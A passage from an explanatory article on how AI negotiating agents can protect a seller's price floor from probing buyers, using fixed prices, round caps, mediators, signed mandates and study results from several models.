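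But the same rule makes acceptances and refusals more informative. An agent that accepts every offer of $600 or more and refuses every lower one gives a buyer the consistent answers that the halving attack requires. The program could make those answers less informative by drawing a new threshold for each negotiation, say between $600 and $700. A buyer who gets the laptop for $670 one week then can't tell whether $620 would work the next. The principal loses sales to buyers whose limits lie between the floor and the threshold drawn, and a patient buyer will eventually notice that the threshold never falls below $600.

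### Pricing extras and capping rounds

Sweeteners work partly because an agent may misjudge their value. The program can prevent this by assigning each sweetener a dollar value and adding it to the cash offer before comparing the total with the floor. If early collection is worth $5, an offer of $590 with early collection counts as $595, which is still below the floor, so the program refuses it however friendly the message is.

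When a deal has many terms, the same idea needs a scoring formula. Kitashima and colleagues score an agreement as

U = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₆e₆

where each e is the value of the chosen option on one term, from 0 to 1, and each w is the importance of that term. The weights add up to 1. The limit then becomes a minimum score instead of a minimum price. (Their prompt for the tool-using agent includes the scoring function, but they didn't test what the function contributed on its own.)

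Someone has to assign a value to each extra, and a buyer can always offer one that isn't on the list. If the program values an unlisted extra at zero, the agent can't overpay for it, but it also misses honest trades, such as a buyer's offer to collect the item and save the seller a $20 trip.

A cap on rounds reduces the number of replies a buyer can learn from. In the weekly halving search, a cap of three offers would have left the buyer with $62.50 of uncertainty instead of less than $4. The cap has to apply to the customer, not just the conversation, or the buyer can get around it by opening a new chat.

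A cap on the number of messages can also backfire, because it may decide who makes the last offer. In Erdogan and colleagues' one-offer game with both limits known, GPT-5.1 sellers got almost nothing when the buyer made the offer, but 97.3% of the surplus in completed deals when the seller made it. When they started a six-message game, they got 74.5%. A cap is therefore better for a seller if it gives the seller's agent the final offer.

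A known deadline may also encourage late demands. In the six-message games with both limits known, GPT-5.1 made an offer at the last opportunity in 17 of 30 negotiations. In 13 of those 17, it asked for more than in its previous proposal.

### What a firm price costs

The crudest defence is for the seller to name one price and never change it. The buyer then has no sequence of offers from which to estimate the seller's limit, and a refusal shows only that the buyer offered less than the named price.

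Suppose the laptop agent's floor is $600 and buyers' limits are spread evenly from $500 to $1,000. At a price p, the share of buyers who can afford the laptop is (1,000 − p)/500, and each sale earns p − 600. The average gain per buyer is

(p − 600)(1,000 − p)/500

which is highest at $800. The agent then earns $200 from 40% of buyers, or $80 on average. The next table compares this with other prices and with two ways of haggling.

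| Seller's approach | Buyers who get the laptop | Seller's average gain | Buyers' average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $900 | 20% | $60 | $10 | $70 |
| Fixed price of $800 | 40% | $80 | $40 | $120 |
| Fixed price of $700 | 60% | $60 | $90 | $150 |
| Haggles and always ends at its floor | 80% | $0 | $160 | $160 |
| Haggles and always gets the midpoint | 80% | $80 | $80 | $160 |

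The best fixed price earns the seller exactly as much as splitting the surplus evenly with every buyer, but it makes half as many sales. That gives a rough test of whether a firm price is worthwhile. An agent that would keep less than half of the surplus by haggling does better with the fixed price, and one that would keep more does worse. At the 28% that informed Claude Opus 4.7 sellers kept in the grocery experiment, haggling would earn about $45 per buyer. At o3's 77% in the tournament, it would earn about $123. (This assumes the same share with every buyer and no failed deals, and both figures come from other goods and other opponents.)

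A firm price can still reveal the floor. The best price is halfway between the floor and $1,000, so a buyer who knows the range of limits and assumes the seller calculated correctly can work back from $800 to $600. The buyer can't use this knowledge unless the agent gives way, but holding firm is difficult. If someone offers $750, refusing costs the principal $150 that day. A program can follow a rule to hold firm more reliably than a person can, but buyers also have to believe that it will.

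The $40 missing from the total at $800 comes from lost deals with buyers whose limits are between $600 and $800. If both sides reported their limits honestly, a neutral program could recover those deals by collecting the limits in private and setting the price halfway between them, and every profitable deal would go through. But if an agent with a $600 floor reported $733 while buyers stayed honest, its average gain would rise from $80 to about $107, and a third of the profitable deals would fail.

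Erdogan and colleagues cite a classic result from Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite's 1983 paper, *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*. If both sides can walk away, each reports whatever suits it, and no outsider adds money, no bargaining rule can guarantee that every profitable deal goes through. The result applies when the two limits are independent and their possible ranges overlap, so that a profitable deal is possible but not certain. A better defence can therefore reduce the number of deals lost because limits are private, but it can't prevent every loss.

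### When openness pays

If keeping limits secret prevents deals, revealing them might lead to more agreements. Erdogan and colleagues tested this in a study published in November 2026, in which ten models each bargained against a copy of itself. They used 15 pairs of limits, all with a price between them that would profit both sides. In the first condition, each agent knew its own limit and that both limits had been drawn from the range 20 to 100. In the second, the agents also knew that a profitable price existed. In the third, they knew both limits.

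With the seller's limit s, the buyer's limit b and the price p, the score for a deal was

4(b − p)(p − s)/(b − s)²

An even split scores 1, and a failed negotiation scores 0. In six-message games, revealing both limits, rather than only that a profitable price existed, raised the average score for seven of the ten models. GPT-6 Sol's average rose from 0.71 to 0.83, but GPT-5.1's fell from 0.77 to 0.57 and Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17.

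Grok 4.7 reached agreement in 100% of negotiations when it had both limits, up from 80%. But the typical agreement became very lopsided, and the average score fell from 0.89 to 0.17. For the laptop, a score of 0.89 corresponds to a price of about $700 or $800, and 0.17 to about $613 or $887.

The effect of revealing limits also depended on the size of the surplus. Erdogan and colleagues also paired four of the models with each other. When the limits were no more than 15 apart, revealing them raised the score of every pairing, by 8 to 78 percentage points. When they were more than 35 apart, all three pairings that included GPT-5.1 lost 13 to 28 points. This makes sense, since a narrow zone of possible agreement is easy to miss and leaves little to bargain over. A principal whose floor is just under what buyers will pay may therefore have more reason to reveal it than one whose floor is $300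 below that price.

So secrecy isn't always best for the two sides together, but it can still be best for one of them, depending on who makes the offers. In another test, the researchers told only the seller both limits. Compared with telling both sides only that a profitable price existed, this raised the seller's average gain for all ten models in two-message games where the seller made the offer. When the buyer made the offer, the seller's gain stayed the same or fell for nine of the ten, so a seller's leaked limit is most dangerous when the buyer can use it to make a final offer.

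The experiment also made openness easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers gave both agents the true figures. A real agent that announces a $600 floor can't prove it, and a sensible buyer will suspect that the true floor is lower.

One compromise is for a neutral program to tell both sides only whether their limits overlap. Each side should get only one check, because a buyer who could submit different limits could find the seller's limit by binary search. Another compromise is a mediator that receives both sides' information and proposes a deal. Erdogan and colleagues tried this in a separate game about trading resources. With all four models tested, a mediator that had everyone's exact valuations came close to the maximum total gain. When the traders were given the same valuations, total gains were lower than when they were told only how the other side ranked the resources.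 But the researchers gave the mediator true valuations. If the traders reported their own, they would have the same reason to exaggerate as the laptop agent that reports $733.

### Signed mandates and when to ask the principal

Some defences depend on rules outside the conversation. In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers represent a client in a negotiation while respecting a fair outcome. According to NDTV Profit's account of the story, the company is examining "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. The report relies on unnamed sources and Anthropic declined to comment, so these are ideas under discussion rather than a policy.

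One idea is a digitally signed document that confirms the user's instructions and the rules the agent must follow. Clubic compares it to a mandate in French civil law, under which a representative can't exceed the authority granted, though an AI agent isn't a legal person. If the document includes the $600 floor, anyone who reads it learns the floor. If it only authorises sales at $800 or more, it makes a firm price believable, because the buyer can check that the agent has no power to go lower. The principal then loses sales to buyers who would pay at least $600 but less than $800, as with any fixed price of $800, and a buyer might still hope that the principal will later issue a new mandate with a lower minimum.

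Anthropic is also considering how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation, and how to make it wary of other agents but not overly suspicious. A user who is consulted might notice that a buyer is raising the offer by $10 at a time. The user could also fill gaps in the agent's knowledge, which were the main weakness in Anthropic's book market.

Consultation can also leak information. If the agent answers an offer of $620 immediately but takes an hour over $590, the buyer has a good idea of where the floor is. Consulting after every third offer, whatever its size, would avoid this but slow down every sale.

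The book-trading report also compares agents with human representatives, according to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. Anthropic's researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether they have understood their client. Such an exam could also test the agent against a buyer who raises the offer in small steps, and measure how close the buyer gets to the agent's floor.
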